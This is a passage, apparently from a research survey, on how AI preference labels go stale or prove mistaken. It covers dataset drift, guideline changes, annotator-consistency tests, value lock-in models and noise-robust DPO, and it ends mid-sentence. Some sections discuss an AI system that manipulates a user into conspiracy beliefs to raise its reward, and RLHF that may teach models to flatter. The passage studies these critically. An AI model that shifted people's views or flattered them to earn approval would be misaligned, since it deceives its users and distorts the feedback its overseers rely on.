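A dataset's age alone is a poor guide to how many of its answers have gone out of date. BoolQ and Natural Questions came out two months apart, but BoolQ's drift score is more than twice as high.

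The drift scores probably overstate how many answers have expired, partly because they also count answers that were wrong from the start. Retrieval errors may also inflate them. When annotators checked 105 of the retrieved answers, 89.52% accurately reflected the evidence found. If every failed retrieval looked like an expired answer, the true drift for Natural Questions would be about (24.19 − 10.48) / (100 − 10.48) ≈ 15%.

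The highest misleading rates call for caution. A question can count toward this rate only if its recorded and current answers differ, so the rate should not exceed the drift score. GPT-4o-mini's misleading rate on Natural Questions is 24.06%, just below the drift score of 24.19%. This means it gave the supposedly current answer to nearly every question whose recorded answer had drifted, which is surprising for a model released a year before the search. The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to extract the current answers from the search results, so the high rate may partly reflect agreement between the model's own outputs.

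SelfAware lists China as the world's most populous country, but the correct answer is now India. Jiang and colleagues mention that SelfAware draws on datasets from 2016 to 2018, so China was probably the right answer when someone first recorded it. To decide whether such a label is stale or mistaken, a developer needs the date of the original judgment, which may be years before the dataset's release.

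Whether a label is stale also depends on the prompt. Suppose an annotator in 2018 preferred a response that named China as the most populous country. That label is now stale if the user asked which country has the most people, but it is still right if the user pasted in a 2018 article and asked which country the article listed as most populous. BoolQ supplies a passage with each question, and many of these passages are out of date. When one model was given the passage, its answers matched the recorded answers more often than the current facts, by 12.22 percentage points. Without the passage, its answers matched the current facts slightly more often.

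### When people's views change

A guideline can stay the same while the behaviour it requires changes. "Mental retardation" was once a standard clinical term in the United States, but in 2010 Congress replaced it with "intellectual disability" in federal health, education and labour law. An annotator asked to prefer respectful wording could have accepted the older term in the 1980s but should reject it today.

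Changes of this size are hard to find in preference data because chatbot datasets go back only a few years. A new round of labels may also come from different people. If 60% of annotators preferred one kind of response in 2022 and 40% did in 2026, the norm may have changed, or the developer may have hired annotators in another country.

An annotator's change of mind makes a label stale only if the guideline asked for their own opinion. If the guideline gave a rule, the annotator's later view of that rule is irrelevant, and a careful second reading can only show that the first was mistaken. For opinions, the closest thing to a documented case comes from the kidney-allocation study by Keswani and colleagues. Some participants simplified their decisions over several sessions, but the study cannot confirm that reflection was the cause.

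### What makes an earlier norm count

Whether a label is stale depends on which standard was in force when the annotator assigned it. A rule can reasonably be counted as in force, even if it was a bad one, if someone with authority over the project had issued it and annotators could have known about it.

Suppose a developer told annotators in 2022 to prefer a confident answer to an honest "I don't know" because customers liked confidence. Most annotators thought this was wrong, and the developer has since reversed the rule. The labels from annotators who followed the rule are stale. Those who chose the honest answer anyway gave labels that were mistaken under the rule at the time, even though they arguably behaved better and today's reviewers agree with them.

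This verdict separates whether the annotator applied the instructions from whether the instructions were any good, though it sounds unfair. If a developer counted every objection to a bad rule as correct, the error rate would no longer measure how carefully annotators worked. The definition is less harsh if the same guideline also required truthfulness, because the instructions then conflicted and a careful annotator could have given either label without making a mistake.

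Gaps in a guideline raise a similar problem. Mu and colleagues describe annotators who ranked responses about self-harm higher if they gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not help users elsewhere. If the prompt showed that the user lived in another country, the label is mistaken, because a careful annotator should have noticed. If the prompt gave no location and the guideline did not mention the issue, the label was acceptable at the time but becomes stale once the developer adds a rule against country-specific advice.

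Yuan and colleagues go further, calling the old refusal policy "an appropriate posture for early non-reasoning models" such as GPT-4 at its launch in 2023. They reason that newer models can handle borderline requests with more nuance. If they are right, the norm depends on the model as well as the date. A developer training a small, weak model today might still want it to refuse such requests outright, so labels that are stale for GPT-5 could be right for that model. But Yuan and colleagues are assessing their own company's earlier policy, and their experiments do not test this claim. They compared the two kinds of training on recent reasoning models, not on a model like the original GPT-4.

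Nobody should mark a label as permanently stale, because the developer may return to the rule it was collected under. For example, a developer might collect correct labels in 2022 under a rule that favors refusing to answer questions about painkiller doses. In 2024 it switches to preferring careful answers and collects new labels that are correct under that rule. In 2026 it returns to the first rule. The labels from 2022 were stale for two years but are now right again, and those from 2024 are stale.

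If the developer deleted the 2022 labels when it changed the rule, it has lost 1,000 good examples. If it flipped them, it now has 2,000 labels that are wrong by its own standard. Giving older labels less weight would favour the wrong half of the data. It is safer to store the guideline version with each label and recheck the label's status whenever the rules change. Labels that depend on facts need the same treatment, since the retraction of a trial can restore the medical advice it seemed to refute.

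### The argument for the latest judgment

Most developers train on current judgment where they can. The case for doing so can be set out in four premises.

1. The developer is training a model for people who will use it from now on.
2. When the old and current standards conflict on a pair, the model can follow only one of them.
3. People who judge later can draw on everything that earlier judges knew, as well as what has come to light since.
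4. The better-informed judgment should win.

Therefore the developer should train on the latest judgment.

The argument works well for expired facts. A chatbot user today doesn't benefit from an old answer about which country has the largest population, unless they are asking about the past. The argument works less well for guideline changes. In those cases, annotators should apply the new rule simply because the developer is entitled to decide how its product behaves, even if the new rule is no better. Someone who prefers Meta's earlier hate-speech rules won't think the new ones are better just because they are newer.

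The premise that later judges know more is the easiest to attack. People can be tired when they judge again, which is one possible reason for the simpler decisions in the kidney study. For people whose answers never settle, Keswani and colleagues suggest either waiting for clearer preferences or using the current ones while showing them where they have been inconsistent.

Annotators may also feel pressure to predict the majority's choice instead of giving their own if they know that the vendor removes work by people who often disagree with the rest, as HelpSteer2's vendor did. Their later labels may then agree better with everyone else's even though they haven't changed their minds.

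AI systems may have influenced the later judgment. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's views on policy issues shifted after they wrote with the help of an opinionated language model. In another, short conversations with an AI system reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The second result suggests that AI influence alone doesn't disqualify a judgment, since the participants probably ended up with more accurate beliefs. It matters more whether they changed their minds because of evidence or because of flattery and repetition.

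A model trained on old labels can shape annotators' opinions. If those annotators then label new data, their agreement with the model is not independent evidence that it is right.

A judge with more information may disagree with an earlier label only because they have different values. A former smoker and a current smoker can know the same facts about tobacco and still disagree about how strongly a chatbot should discourage it. If one person has held both views, the later view isn't better just because it came later.

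Today's judgment will also be old in a few years. Defenders of the argument can reasonably reply that a developer has to train on something, and that today's judgment is the best available. But they need to support that claim with something other than the date, such as evidence that reviewers had better information or more time.

### Choosing between earlier and later preferences

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies the same choice for AI systems that act on a person's behalf. In its opening example, Alice asks an assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, but later tells it to ignore this and help her order fast food. The paper models such cases by letting a person's reward function, which scores the AI's actions, change over time and in response to those actions.

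Another example shows the risk of relying on whatever a person currently thinks. An AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. He dislikes them at first, so he scores the first exposure at −100. But that exposure makes him a believer, and he scores each later one at +100. After three exposures the total is +100, so a system that maximises the total of Bob's reactions, each scored by his views at the time, will convert him even though he was opposed at the start.

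Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose evaluation should count.

| Rule | Evaluation that counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's view at each moment | Rewards the AI for making people easier to please |
| Final | The person's view at the end | Permits any influence that ends in approval |
| Initial | The person's view at the start | Can lock people into old views |
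| Natural shifts | The views they would have developed without the AI | Gives up on the AI helping them develop better views |
| Constrained real-time | Their view at each moment, but the AI must not alter how their views develop | May leave the AI able to do almost nothing |
| Myopic | Their immediate reaction, ignoring the future | Still rewards quick tricks such as clickbait |
| Privileged | One set of preferences chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
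| Unambiguous desirability | Every view the person could come to hold must rate the AI at least as highly as inaction | Sometimes only inaction passes |

Letting the latest judgment override earlier ones resembles the final rule. Carroll and colleagues also place standard RLHF close to this rule, because annotators judge responses after reading them. They suggest that this may help explain why models learn to flatter. The risk of an AI influencing its judges depends on how much access it has to them. A user who rates a chatbot after weeks of conversation is more exposed to its influence than a committee that revises a guideline without consulting the chatbot.

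Training only on old labels resembles the initial rule. Keeping only the pairs on which the old and new standards agree would be the nearest equivalent to unambiguous desirability. This avoids choosing between the standards, but the model learns nothing from the pairs where the norm changed.

The team also points out that the mathematics cannot identify the right rule. The numbers in Bob's case could also describe a different story, in which the same influence seems welcome. Labels cannot identify the right rule either, as the kidney study showed.

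The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, whose work Tomašev and colleagues discuss, avoids choosing a single moment. He proposes that people whose values change should weigh the values of their past, present and expected future selves:

U(a) = w_past · u_past(a) + w_present · u_present(a) + w_future · u_future(a).

Here u is how much each self values option a, and the weights w add up to 1. Suppose an annotator used to favour the refusal in the painkiller example by 3 points, now favours the careful answer by 2, and expects to keep favouring it by 2. With equal weights, the careful answer wins by (−3 + 2 + 2) / 3 ≈ 0.3. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on the past, present and future selves, the refusal wins by 1.5 − 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.5.

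The outcome therefore depends on the weights, which the formula does not supply. The formula also requires a common scale for how much each self cares, but many preference labels record only which response the annotator chose. Still, it shows how extreme the usual choices are, because training only on current judgment or only on old labels gives one self all the weight and the other none.

### A model of value lock-in

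Value lock-in means that people or institutions become stuck with values they would otherwise have outgrown. Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, built a mathematical model of how personal AI assistants could cause it. V stands for a user's values, M for the assistant's picture of those values, and E for the values that would serve people best in current conditions. In the simplest version,

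dV/dt = α(M − V) + w(E − V),

dM/dt = λ(V − M).

The assistant pulls the user towards its picture of them with strength α, experience pulls the user towards E with strength w, and the assistant updates its picture at rate λ.

Suppose conditions change at a steady speed v. In the long run, V and M also move at speed v, so the second equation gives V − M = v/λ. Putting this into the first equation gives the distance by which the user trails behind:

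E − V = (v/w)(1 + α/λ).

With the team's default settings, w is 0.05 and both α and λ are 0.1. The user then trails by 40v, or 40 time steps' worth of change, compared with 20 steps if the assistant has no pull. Raising λ to 0.5 reduces the lag to 24 steps, while raising α to 0.4 and leaving λ at 0.1 increases it to 100. A strong pull does much less harm if the assistant keeps its picture up to date. A developer that rarely replaces old preference labels is like an assistant with a low λ.

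In an extended version, institutions adapt to what people believe, so E itself depends on V. If v₀ is the speed at which outside forces alone would change conditions and κ is how strongly institutions follow public opinion, the long-run speed becomes

v = v₀ / (1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ)).

When κ equals w, this is half of v₀ if the assistant exerts no pull and a third of v₀ if α equals λ. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation" because individuals and institutions slow each other down. It also makes current judgment harder to use as a check on old labels. If AI systems trained on those labels have helped keep opinion where it was, today's reviewers may agree with the labels for that reason.

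Tomašev and colleagues prove that, in the basic model with steady change, a stronger pull always leaves people worse off. This follows largely from the assumptions, since E is by definition where people ought to go and the assistant only pulls them towards their past. They acknowledge that the model does not distinguish adaptive change from harmful change, such as the erosion of human rights protections. If E moved in a harmful direction, the lag this pull causes would protect people.

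They propose an assistant whose pull on the user weakens when the user falls behind and recovers once the user catches up. In simulations, this frees users from outdated values after a sudden change in conditions. But the assistant has to measure the distance between V and E, and in practice nobody can observe E. The team says developers would need to rely on substitute signals. If those signals came from current public opinion, the assistant's pull would weaken whenever opinion moved, whether or not the change was an improvement.

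## Tests that could separate the causes

With one old label and one new label for each pair, a developer can see only whether the two match. Suppose they conflict on 22% of the pairs, and the new labels contain no mistakes. The old annotators may have mislabeled those pairs, or they may have labeled them correctly under a rule that has since changed. Or people may be evenly divided on 44% of the pairs, in which case any two people would conflict on about half of those. Many mixtures of these causes would give the same figure, so the developer needs a different kind of information to separate them.

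Survey researchers face the same problem when they ask people a question twice. A changed answer may reflect a new opinion or an unreliable response, and two rounds can't show which, but a third can under some assumptions. If people changed their minds for good between the first two rounds, their third answers should resemble their second more than their first. If they only vary around a settled view, their third answers should be equally close to both.

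Let c₁₂ be 1 minus twice the share of labels that people reversed between rounds 1 and 2, and define c₂₃ and c₁₃ in the same way. If people are equally inconsistent in every round, and a change of mind in one interval does not depend on what happened in the other, then

c₁₂ = R · S₁₂, c₂₃ = R · S₂₃ and c₁₃ = R · S₁₂ · S₂₃, so R = c₁₂ · c₂₃ / c₁₃.

R is 1 if people are perfectly consistent, and S is 1 for an interval in which no views changed. Suppose annotators reverse 20% of their labels between rounds 1 and 2, and 20% between rounds 2 and 3, while 27.5% of labels differ between rounds 1 and 3. Subtracting twice each fraction from 1 gives 0.6, 0.6 and 0.45, so R = 0.6 × 0.6 / 0.45 = 0.8, and S = 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75 for each interval. Inconsistency alone would then reverse 10% of the labels, and views changed on 12.5% of the pairs in each interval. If only 20% of labels differ between rounds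 1 and 3, R is 0.6 and S is 1, which means nobody changed their mind.

According to *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability*, the method's estimates can vary widely from sample to sample, and small departures from the assumed pattern of change can bias them badly. Kiley and Vaisey's *Measuring Change and Stability in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (2020) compares how well settled views and lasting changes of mind fit the answers to 183 questions that a US survey put repeatedly to the same people between 2006 and 2014. Settled views fit somewhat better, so people who reverse an answer after a few years may often hold the same view as before.

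Developers can seldom collect more rounds of labels for old preference data because the original annotators may no longer be available. Labels from other people are only a partial substitute. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) cites earlier work concluding that estimating error rates takes at least three informative labels per item. But three labels from 2022 would only show how often annotators made mistakes that year, not whether the labeling rule has changed since.

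### The reliability-stability matrix

In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie and colleagues propose looking at both agreement between annotators (reliability) and each annotator's agreement with themselves over time (stability). Rating each as high or low gives four combinations.

| | People disagree with one another | People agree with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals repeat their labels | Varied perspectives, high subjectivity | Straightforward item, good quality |
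| Individuals change their labels | Ambiguous or difficult item, or poor quality | Systematic errors, or changed values |

The team expects few items in the bottom right cell because people who are inconsistent should rarely agree with one another, except by chance or through mass spamming. They make an exception for shifts in a whole population's values, which may follow movements like #MeToo and Black Lives Matter.

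A label that went stale because everyone's views changed would fall in this cell. Suppose all annotators prefer the refusal in the painkiller example in 2022 and all prefer the careful answer in 2026. They agree with one another each time, but nobody gives the same label twice. A software fault that swapped the two responses in one of the rounds would produce the same pattern, so the matrix can't separate these stale labels from that kind of mistaken label.

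Other cases end up in the wrong cell. If only half the annotators have adopted the new norm by the second round, the annotators will disagree with one another and many will have changed their labels, which looks like ambiguity. An annotator who misreads the guideline the same way both times will look like someone with a different perspective.

To test the matrix, the team chose 50 items with high disagreement in the original labels from each of four existing datasets. The tasks were to judge whether a text was offensive, whether its sentiment was positive, negative or neither, whether one sentence followed from another (entailment), and whether an expression such as "it" referred to anything (anaphora). Thirty US crowdworkers started, and 16 completed all four tasks twice, two weeks apart.

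| Task | Agreed with others | Repeated own label | Ambiguous cell | Subjective cell | Straightforward cell | Errors or changed values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offence | 68.3% | 74.4% | 30% | 18% | 38% | 14% |
| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% | 46% | 10% | 38% | 6% |
| Entailment | 58.6% | 72.6% | 48% | 20% | 28% | 4% |
| Anaphora | 76.2% | 80.5% | 22% | 10% | 56% | 12% |
| Overall | 66.7% | 74.2% | 36.5% | 14.5% | 40% | 9% |

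People repeated 74.2% of their own labels, almost the same rate as in the earlier hate speech study. Individual rates varied much less this time, from 67.5% to 81.5%. Entailment had the largest share of items in the subjective cell, although the team had expected the social tasks (offence and sentiment) to be more subjective than the linguistic ones.

The cell for errors and changed values contained 18 of the 200 items, including 12% of the anaphora items. Norms about what "it" refers to surely didn't change in two weeks, so many of these items probably landed there by chance. With 16 annotators, an item whose true repeat rate is 74% will often score between 63% and 85%. If annotators' answers are independent, this sampling error accounts for roughly two-fifths of the variation in stability between items.

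Abercrombie and colleagues then checked whether the cells matched the reasons for disagreement. Two postdoctoral researchers labelled items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, and resolved their disagreements in discussion with a third author. These labels had no significant relationship with the two measures of agreement (H = 2.734, p = 0.26). The team says the experiment failed to validate its theory.

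The failure may be due to the matrix or to the check. Before their discussion, the two researchers hardly agreed about which items were subjective and which were ambiguous. Kappa was 0.47 for entailment, 0.26 for offence, 0.11 for sentiment and 0.02 for anaphora. Even a perfect matrix would have matched such labels poorly. The experiment also could not test the matrix on changed values, because the relevant norms probably did not change between the rounds.

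In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) present a broader scheme, but it has no category for stale labels. They reviewed 132 publications, interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects, and traced problems to five sources: annotators who did not follow the instructions, unclear instructions, items with too little information, judgments that depend on personal values, and annotators from the wrong population. Each source needs its own remedy, such as retraining annotators or rewriting the instructions. A team that used this scheme when comparing old labels with today's answers would probably classify stale labels as failures to follow instructions.

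Few of the interviewees had measured whether annotators give the same labels a second time. One said of the idea, "I don't know that that's ever been done."

### Dates, topics and annotators

A label that went stale because of a new rule must be older than the rule. If a revision to the guidelines explains the conflicts, they should be common in labels made before the revision and much rarer in labels made after it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest looking for sudden changes in the distribution of labels around guideline updates, new model versions and changes in vendor policy.

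Dates are hard to interpret because developers often change several things at once. In the month that a developer revises its guideline, it may also hire new annotators, redesign the labelling form and start collecting responses from a better model. Any of these could change the conflict rate. For example, older pairs are more likely to contain two poor responses, and people have less reason to agree on which is better under any rule. A new form might add a "both are bad" option, so that annotators no longer have to guess.

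Labels can also shift over time without any official change, as one annotator's did in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*. The items in that study came in random order, so the shift should have affected every kind of paper alike. It was therefore less likely to distort comparisons between kinds of paper than to distort the overall rate.

Developers can use the same idea by comparing the topics that a new rule covers with all other topics:

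effect of the rule = (conflict rate before − after, on covered topics) − (conflict rate before − after, on other topics).

Suppose conflicts fall from 50% to 15% on questions about doses and from 14% to 11% on everything else. The estimate is (50 − 15) − (14 − 11) = 32 percentage points. The subtraction would remove the effect of more careful annotators or a clearer form if they improved labels equally on all topics. The estimate would still be wrong if something else affected only the dose questions, such as assigning them to nurses from that month on.

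A developer first has to find the pairs the rule covers. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a content moderation system that searches a library of past cases by keyword and by similarity of meaning after each policy revision. Moderators then inspect the results and update only the cases the revision affects.

The inspection matters because a label on a topic covered by a revised rule isn't necessarily stale. In the car theft example, an old preference for a refusal over step-by-step instructions is still correct. Developers also have reason to revise rules where annotators have struggled or disagreed, so the covered topics may have more mistakes and lasting disagreements than others.

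Annotator identifiers can also help separate the causes. If one person's labels conflict with current judgment on every topic, carelessness is a likely cause. If the conflicts all concern one topic, the person may have misunderstood a rule or may hold a different view. If many annotators change in the same week, someone probably told them something new. A change that builds up within each session suggests fatigue.

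An annotator's conflict rate also depends on when they worked and what they labelled. Someone who left before the revision will have many conflicts for that reason alone, so a fair test compares them with colleagues who labelled similar pairs in the same weeks.

Agreement among colleagues is weaker evidence than their number suggests. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate this with a standard formula for grouped data,

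D = 1 + (n − 1)ρ,

where n is the size of each group, ρ is how strongly judgments within a group are correlated, and D is the factor by which to divide the number of people. For groups of 200 with ρ = 0.1, D is 20.9, so 1,000 annotators provide about as much independent information as 48. Nobody has measured ρ for preference annotators. But if one vendor trained all 200 people in a group, their shared answer may come from one trainer's reading of the guideline.

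A common rule for diagnosing quality fails on old labels for a similar reason. In *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*, Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026) explain that if moderators agree with one another but not with the experts, they may all have misunderstood the policy and need retraining. Old labels would show the same pattern if the moderators had understood the old policy perfectly and the experts were applying the new one.

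### Written reasons and confidence

A reason the annotator wrote when labeling can show whether the label is stale or mistaken. If the annotator who preferred the refusal wrote "the rules say no doses", and the guideline did prohibit doses at the time, the label is stale. If they wrote "no warnings given" about an answer full of warnings, it is mistaken. If they wrote "a chatbot shouldn't tell strangers this", the reason points to a view they may still hold.

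Reasons people give years later are less reliable. They may have forgotten the old rule, and *Aligning to Illusions* showed that people can defend a choice they never made. Annotators who are asked to review their own explanations, as Weber-Genzel and colleagues asked theirs to do, may also be reluctant to overrule themselves.

*MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) found that when translation evaluators revised existing error marks, they made the fewest changes to their own marks, more to other people's and the most to a machine's. They may have trusted themselves too much, or their own marks may have fitted their standards better. In either case, a new label is more informative if the reviewer can't see the old one.

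Confidence ratings address a different problem, which is to separate people who disagree from people who are unsure. Alaçam, Hoeken and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Subjectivity and Uncertainty for Hate Speech Annotation and Modeling using Gaze*, used a dataset in which 43 people rated 90 German sentences about women. After rating how hateful a sentence was from 1 to 7, each person rated their own certainty from 1 to 5. For each rating, the team calculated

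departure = | average rating by everyone else − this person's rating |.

They then divided the ratings by departure and confidence.

| | Confident | Unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Far from other people's ratings | Subjective opinion: 881 | Subjective uncertainty: 570 |
| Close to other people's ratings | Collective opinion: 1,137 | Collective uncertainty: 775 |

Ratings of the claim that the gender pay gap is not a problem of sexism often fell under subjective uncertainty, meaning that people departed from the average but were not sure of their answers. People gave similar ratings to a claim that women tolerate pain much better than men, but were still unsure.

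The team adjusted the scores to each person's own average and spread, so the counts don't show how often people were confident in absolute terms. The team also didn't ask participants to rate the sentences again, which would have shown whether the confident dissenters were more stable than the unsure ones. Instead, it trained small models to predict individuals' ratings and gave some groups of ratings less weight. Giving confident dissent less weight lowered a model's score from 0.574 to 0.544 under one weighting method, but raised it to 0.628 under another that reduced the weight of the most extreme ratings the most. The groups evidently affect training differently, but this is weak evidence about what the annotators had in mind.

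People can be confident in their labels even when they disagree. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) asked annotators to judge whether a statement followed from a text or a picture, and to rate their confidence from 1 to 6. Confidence was highest when everyone gave the same label but stayed fairly high when they split, which suggests that many firmly held competing interpretations.

For old preference labels, low confidence is useful evidence that an answer was unstable, but high confidence is much less informative. Annotators will be confident whether they have applied a clear rule correctly, misread it, or hold a firm minority view. Even a misclick can come with high confidence, because the annotator is sure of the answer they meant to give.

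### Relabelling under both guidelines

The most direct way to separate stale labels from mistaken ones is to have careful reviewers label the same pair twice, once under the old guideline and once under the new one. The recorded label may match both of their answers, only the first, only the second, or neither.

| Answer under the old guideline | Answer under the new guideline | The recorded label |
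|---|---|---|
| Same as the label | Same as the label | Right then and now |
| Same as the label | Different | Stale |
| Different | Different | Mistaken |
| Different | Same as the label | Mistaken, but now looks right |

If careful reviewers disagree about a pair under the same guideline, there is no single answer to compare its label with, and the developer should treat the pair as contested.

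The nearest published example comes from Tian and colleagues at Pinterest, which keeps a reference set of posts labelled by experts. When a policy changes, the experts relabel the set under the new policy, and a chart shows how many posts move from one label to another, though the team does not publish the numbers. The team compares the new labels with the existing ones, without asking anyone to apply the old policy again. This is reasonable for a reference set, because experts have already checked the old labels and few should be mistaken. Ordinary preference labels contain many mistakes, so the same comparison would not separate stale labels from mistaken ones.

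No published study appears to have applied the full two-guideline test to preference labels, so the case for it rests on reasoning. Several things could also spoil the results.

Reviewers who know today's norms may interpret the old guideline to fit them. Randomly assigning each reviewer to only one guideline reduces this risk, but most people who review chatbot responses now will have some idea of current practice. Reviewers may also make mistakes. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a test of image moderation under varying policies, found that people often misjudge images when a small clause changes the correct answer, even if the reference label is sound.

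The test also needs guidelines that are clear enough to give consistent answers. *CoPE* (2025) describes a small language model trained on contradictory policies. The same post needed different labels under different policies, so the model had to read the policy to label it correctly. The training depended on raters reaching an agreement of at least 0.9 under each policy. A vague guideline from 2022 may fall well short of that. Annotators at the time may have relied on answers in a chat room, as InstructGPT's contractors could. If nobody saved those answers, reviewers today will be missing part of the standard.

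CoPE's approach suggests that language models could do some of the relabelling. At Pinterest, models from 2025 were about as good as a single non-expert moderator at applying the current policy, but worse than the experts. Newer models may well do better. A developer would still need to use known examples to check that a model can follow an outdated rule without reverting to the norms it learned in training.

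The test does not work if the guideline asked for people's own preferences, because reviewers can apply a rule from 2022 but can't reproduce the preferences people had then. It also fails for rules that defer to public opinion. Facts are easier to handle, because a developer can give the reviewers only the information available at the time.

The test has an important advantage over comparing labels by date. Reviewers judge the original pair under both guidelines, using the same form in the same month, so better responses and new interfaces can't explain a difference between their answers.

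### An audit of 1,000 labels

In a hypothetical audit using this test, a developer has 1,000 old labels, each for a different pair. The correct answer has never changed for 800 pairs, and a new rule has reversed it for 100. The other 100 are contested, because the guideline lets the annotator decide and people's settled views are evenly split. Annotators slipped on 10% of the labels in each group. The developer's current answers are assumed, for now, to contain no slips.

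| Pairs | Conflict with current judgment | Agree with current judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 800 settled | 80 mistaken | 720 right |
| 100 reversed by the new rule | 90 stale | 10 mistaken, but now look right |
| 100 contested | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 220 | 780 |

A developer who counted every conflict as a mistake would estimate the error rate at 22%, more than double the true rate. Treating every conflict as stale would be right for only 90 of the 220. An audit limited to the conflicts would also miss the 10 mistakes on the reversed pairs.

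If reviewers make no errors, the two-guideline test sorts all the settled and reversed pairs correctly. The 80 mistaken labels on settled pairs differ from the answer under both guidelines. The 90 stale labels match the answer under the old guideline but not the new one, while the 10 hidden mistakes match the answer under the new guideline but not the old one. On the 100 contested pairs, reviewers disagree with each other under both guidelines.

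Real reviewers also make mistakes, so one reviewer per guideline isn't enough. Suppose reviewers err independently on 5% of the 900 pairs that have a correct answer and are equally likely to take either side on the contested ones. About 144 labels would then look stale, but only 81 of them would be stale. Most of the rest would be 34 sound labels that the reviewer using the new guideline wrongly rejected and 25 labels on contested pairs.

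Five reviewers for each guideline do much better. The developer could set a pair aside as contested whenever either panel splits three to two. This would remove about 86 of the 100 contested pairs and about 40 of the other 900. Among the remaining pairs, about 90 labels would look stale, and 86 of those would be stale. Checking 1,000 old labels this way takes 10,000 new judgments.

The developer can avoid most of this work by relabeling only selected pairs. Relabeling the 220 conflicts and the 10 agreeing labels on the rule's topic would take 2,300 judgments, assuming a search finds exactly the pairs on that topic. This would still miss the 50 contested labels that happen to agree with current judgment. A random sample of 100 from the remaining 770 pairs would include six or seven of them, enough for a rough estimate of how many there are.

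Some labels on contested pairs are also slips, where the annotator recorded the opposite of what they thought. There should be about 10, half of them among the conflicts, but the test can't identify them because only the original annotators could have done so.

Reviewers may also split because they have no settled view, in which case their labels do not record a lasting disagreement. The developer can test for this by asking the same reviewers again a few weeks later. If they hold firm views and slip 10% of the time, they will repeat 82% of their answers, by the baseline formula for reversals. If they are choosing at random, they will repeat half. The difference would be obvious over 100 pairs with five reviewers each. On a single pair, the five reviewers would repeat about four answers in the first case and two or three in the second, a difference that could easily be chance. The retest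 can therefore show which kind of disagreement is typical of the contested pairs, but not which kind each pair has.

### The records a diagnosis needs

Each of these tests depends on information that a bare preference label doesn't contain.

| Record | What it helps to test | Usual availability |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the label | Whether conflicts came before a rule change | Often available |
| Annotator identifier | Whether conflicts follow particular people | Available only sometimes |
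| Guideline version and later clarifications | Whether the label was right when given | Not among the usual fields |
| Repeated pairs | How often people reverse their own labels | Usually missing |
| Reworded versions of the same question | Whether answers depend on wording | Usually missing |
| Confidence rating | Whether the annotator was unsure | Often left out or reduced to yes or no |
| Workload, breaks and task assignments | Whether fatigue or a change of staff explains a shift | Usually missing |

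Some of these records take little extra work to collect. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that repeating even 5% of the items would provide useful but partial information. Alaçam and colleagues note that many studies already collect confidence ratings but drop or simplify them before releasing the data.

Preserving the guideline is harder than it looks, because the developer's copy may differ from the one annotators used. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) quotes an expert as saying that clients provide guidelines but "we frequently revise them to improve efficiency". It also reports that details get lost when work passes between the client, annotators and quality checkers, and that some projects have too few records for anyone to trace a decision afterwards.

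A large company can keep such records, as Pinterest does by tying every label to a fixed version of its policy. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), also from Pinterest, adds that the company keeps versions of the prompts it gives to language models and periodically relabels older material so that figures from different periods remain comparable. When a language model supplies the labels, its version also matters, because an update can change the labels even when the policy stays the same.

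Even a list of rule changes is useful. *PrionNER* (2026), a dataset of terms from research on prion diseases, includes a table of the rules that its two annotators revised during the work. For example, they did not mark "brain" as an anatomical location at first, but later they did. The team merged the annotators' work into one final version without keeping separate copies, so nobody can count how many labels each revision affected. But anyone who found an early draft with "brain" unmarked could tell from the table that the annotator had probably followed the rule in force at the time.

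## Training methods built for each cause

A developer can correct for mistaken, stale, contested or unstable labels during training, but each correction assumes something about how the labels arose. Keswani and colleagues note that reweighting suits genuine changes in people's preferences, while methods that tolerate noise suit random variation. A developer therefore needs at least a rough idea of what caused the problem before choosing between them.

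### Relabelling suspected mistakes

The simplest way to correct a mistaken preference label is to swap the chosen and rejected responses. This helps only if the developer is usually right about which labels are wrong. If a search flags 100 labels and 80 are wrong, flipping them all leaves 20 errors. If only 40 are wrong, flipping raises the number of errors to 60. Removing those 100 labels would get rid of the 40 errors but also discard 60 correct ones.

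Wang and colleagues ranked preference labels by a vote among ten reward models, and the vote seems accurate enough at the bottom of the ranking to justify flipping those labels. GPT-4 agreed with only 16.4% of the lowest 500 labels in the validation set, so flipping them would raise agreement to about 84%. Flipping the lowest-ranked tenth of the training labels also clearly improved a reward model trained on just those labels.

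The team also flipped the lowest tenth of the labels, trained reward models on the changed data, and used those models to train chatbots. GPT-4 compared two of these chatbots with one based on the original labels. On harmlessness, the two new chatbots won 59% and 66% of the comparisons and lost at most 10%. On helpfulness, they won 20% to 28% and lost 16% to 20%. GPT-4 might also have preferred the new chatbots if some of the flipped labels were stale, so these gains don't show that the labels were mistaken.

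Flipping labels doesn't help when the ten models' average margin is near zero, because GPT-4 agreed with about half of those labels. For uncertain labels, the team used label smoothing, which trains the model towards, for example, 90% confidence in the recorded choice instead of 100%.

### Correcting for a known rate of mistakes

Developers who can't tell which labels are wrong may still know roughly how many are. A noise-robust loss is a training objective that uses this rate to correct for the errors. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that every label had the same probability ε of being flipped, whatever the pair, and that ε is below one half. If L is the ordinary DPO loss on the recorded label and L′ is the loss on the reversed label, their method (rDPO) minimises

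L_robust = ((1 − ε)L − εL′) / (1 − 2ε).

Suppose ε is 10% and the model favours the better response by a reward difference of 2. The ordinary loss is 0.127 if the label is correct and 2.127 if it is flipped, so flips raise the average loss to 0.327. The robust loss is −0.123 for the correct label and 2.377 for the flipped one. Its average is

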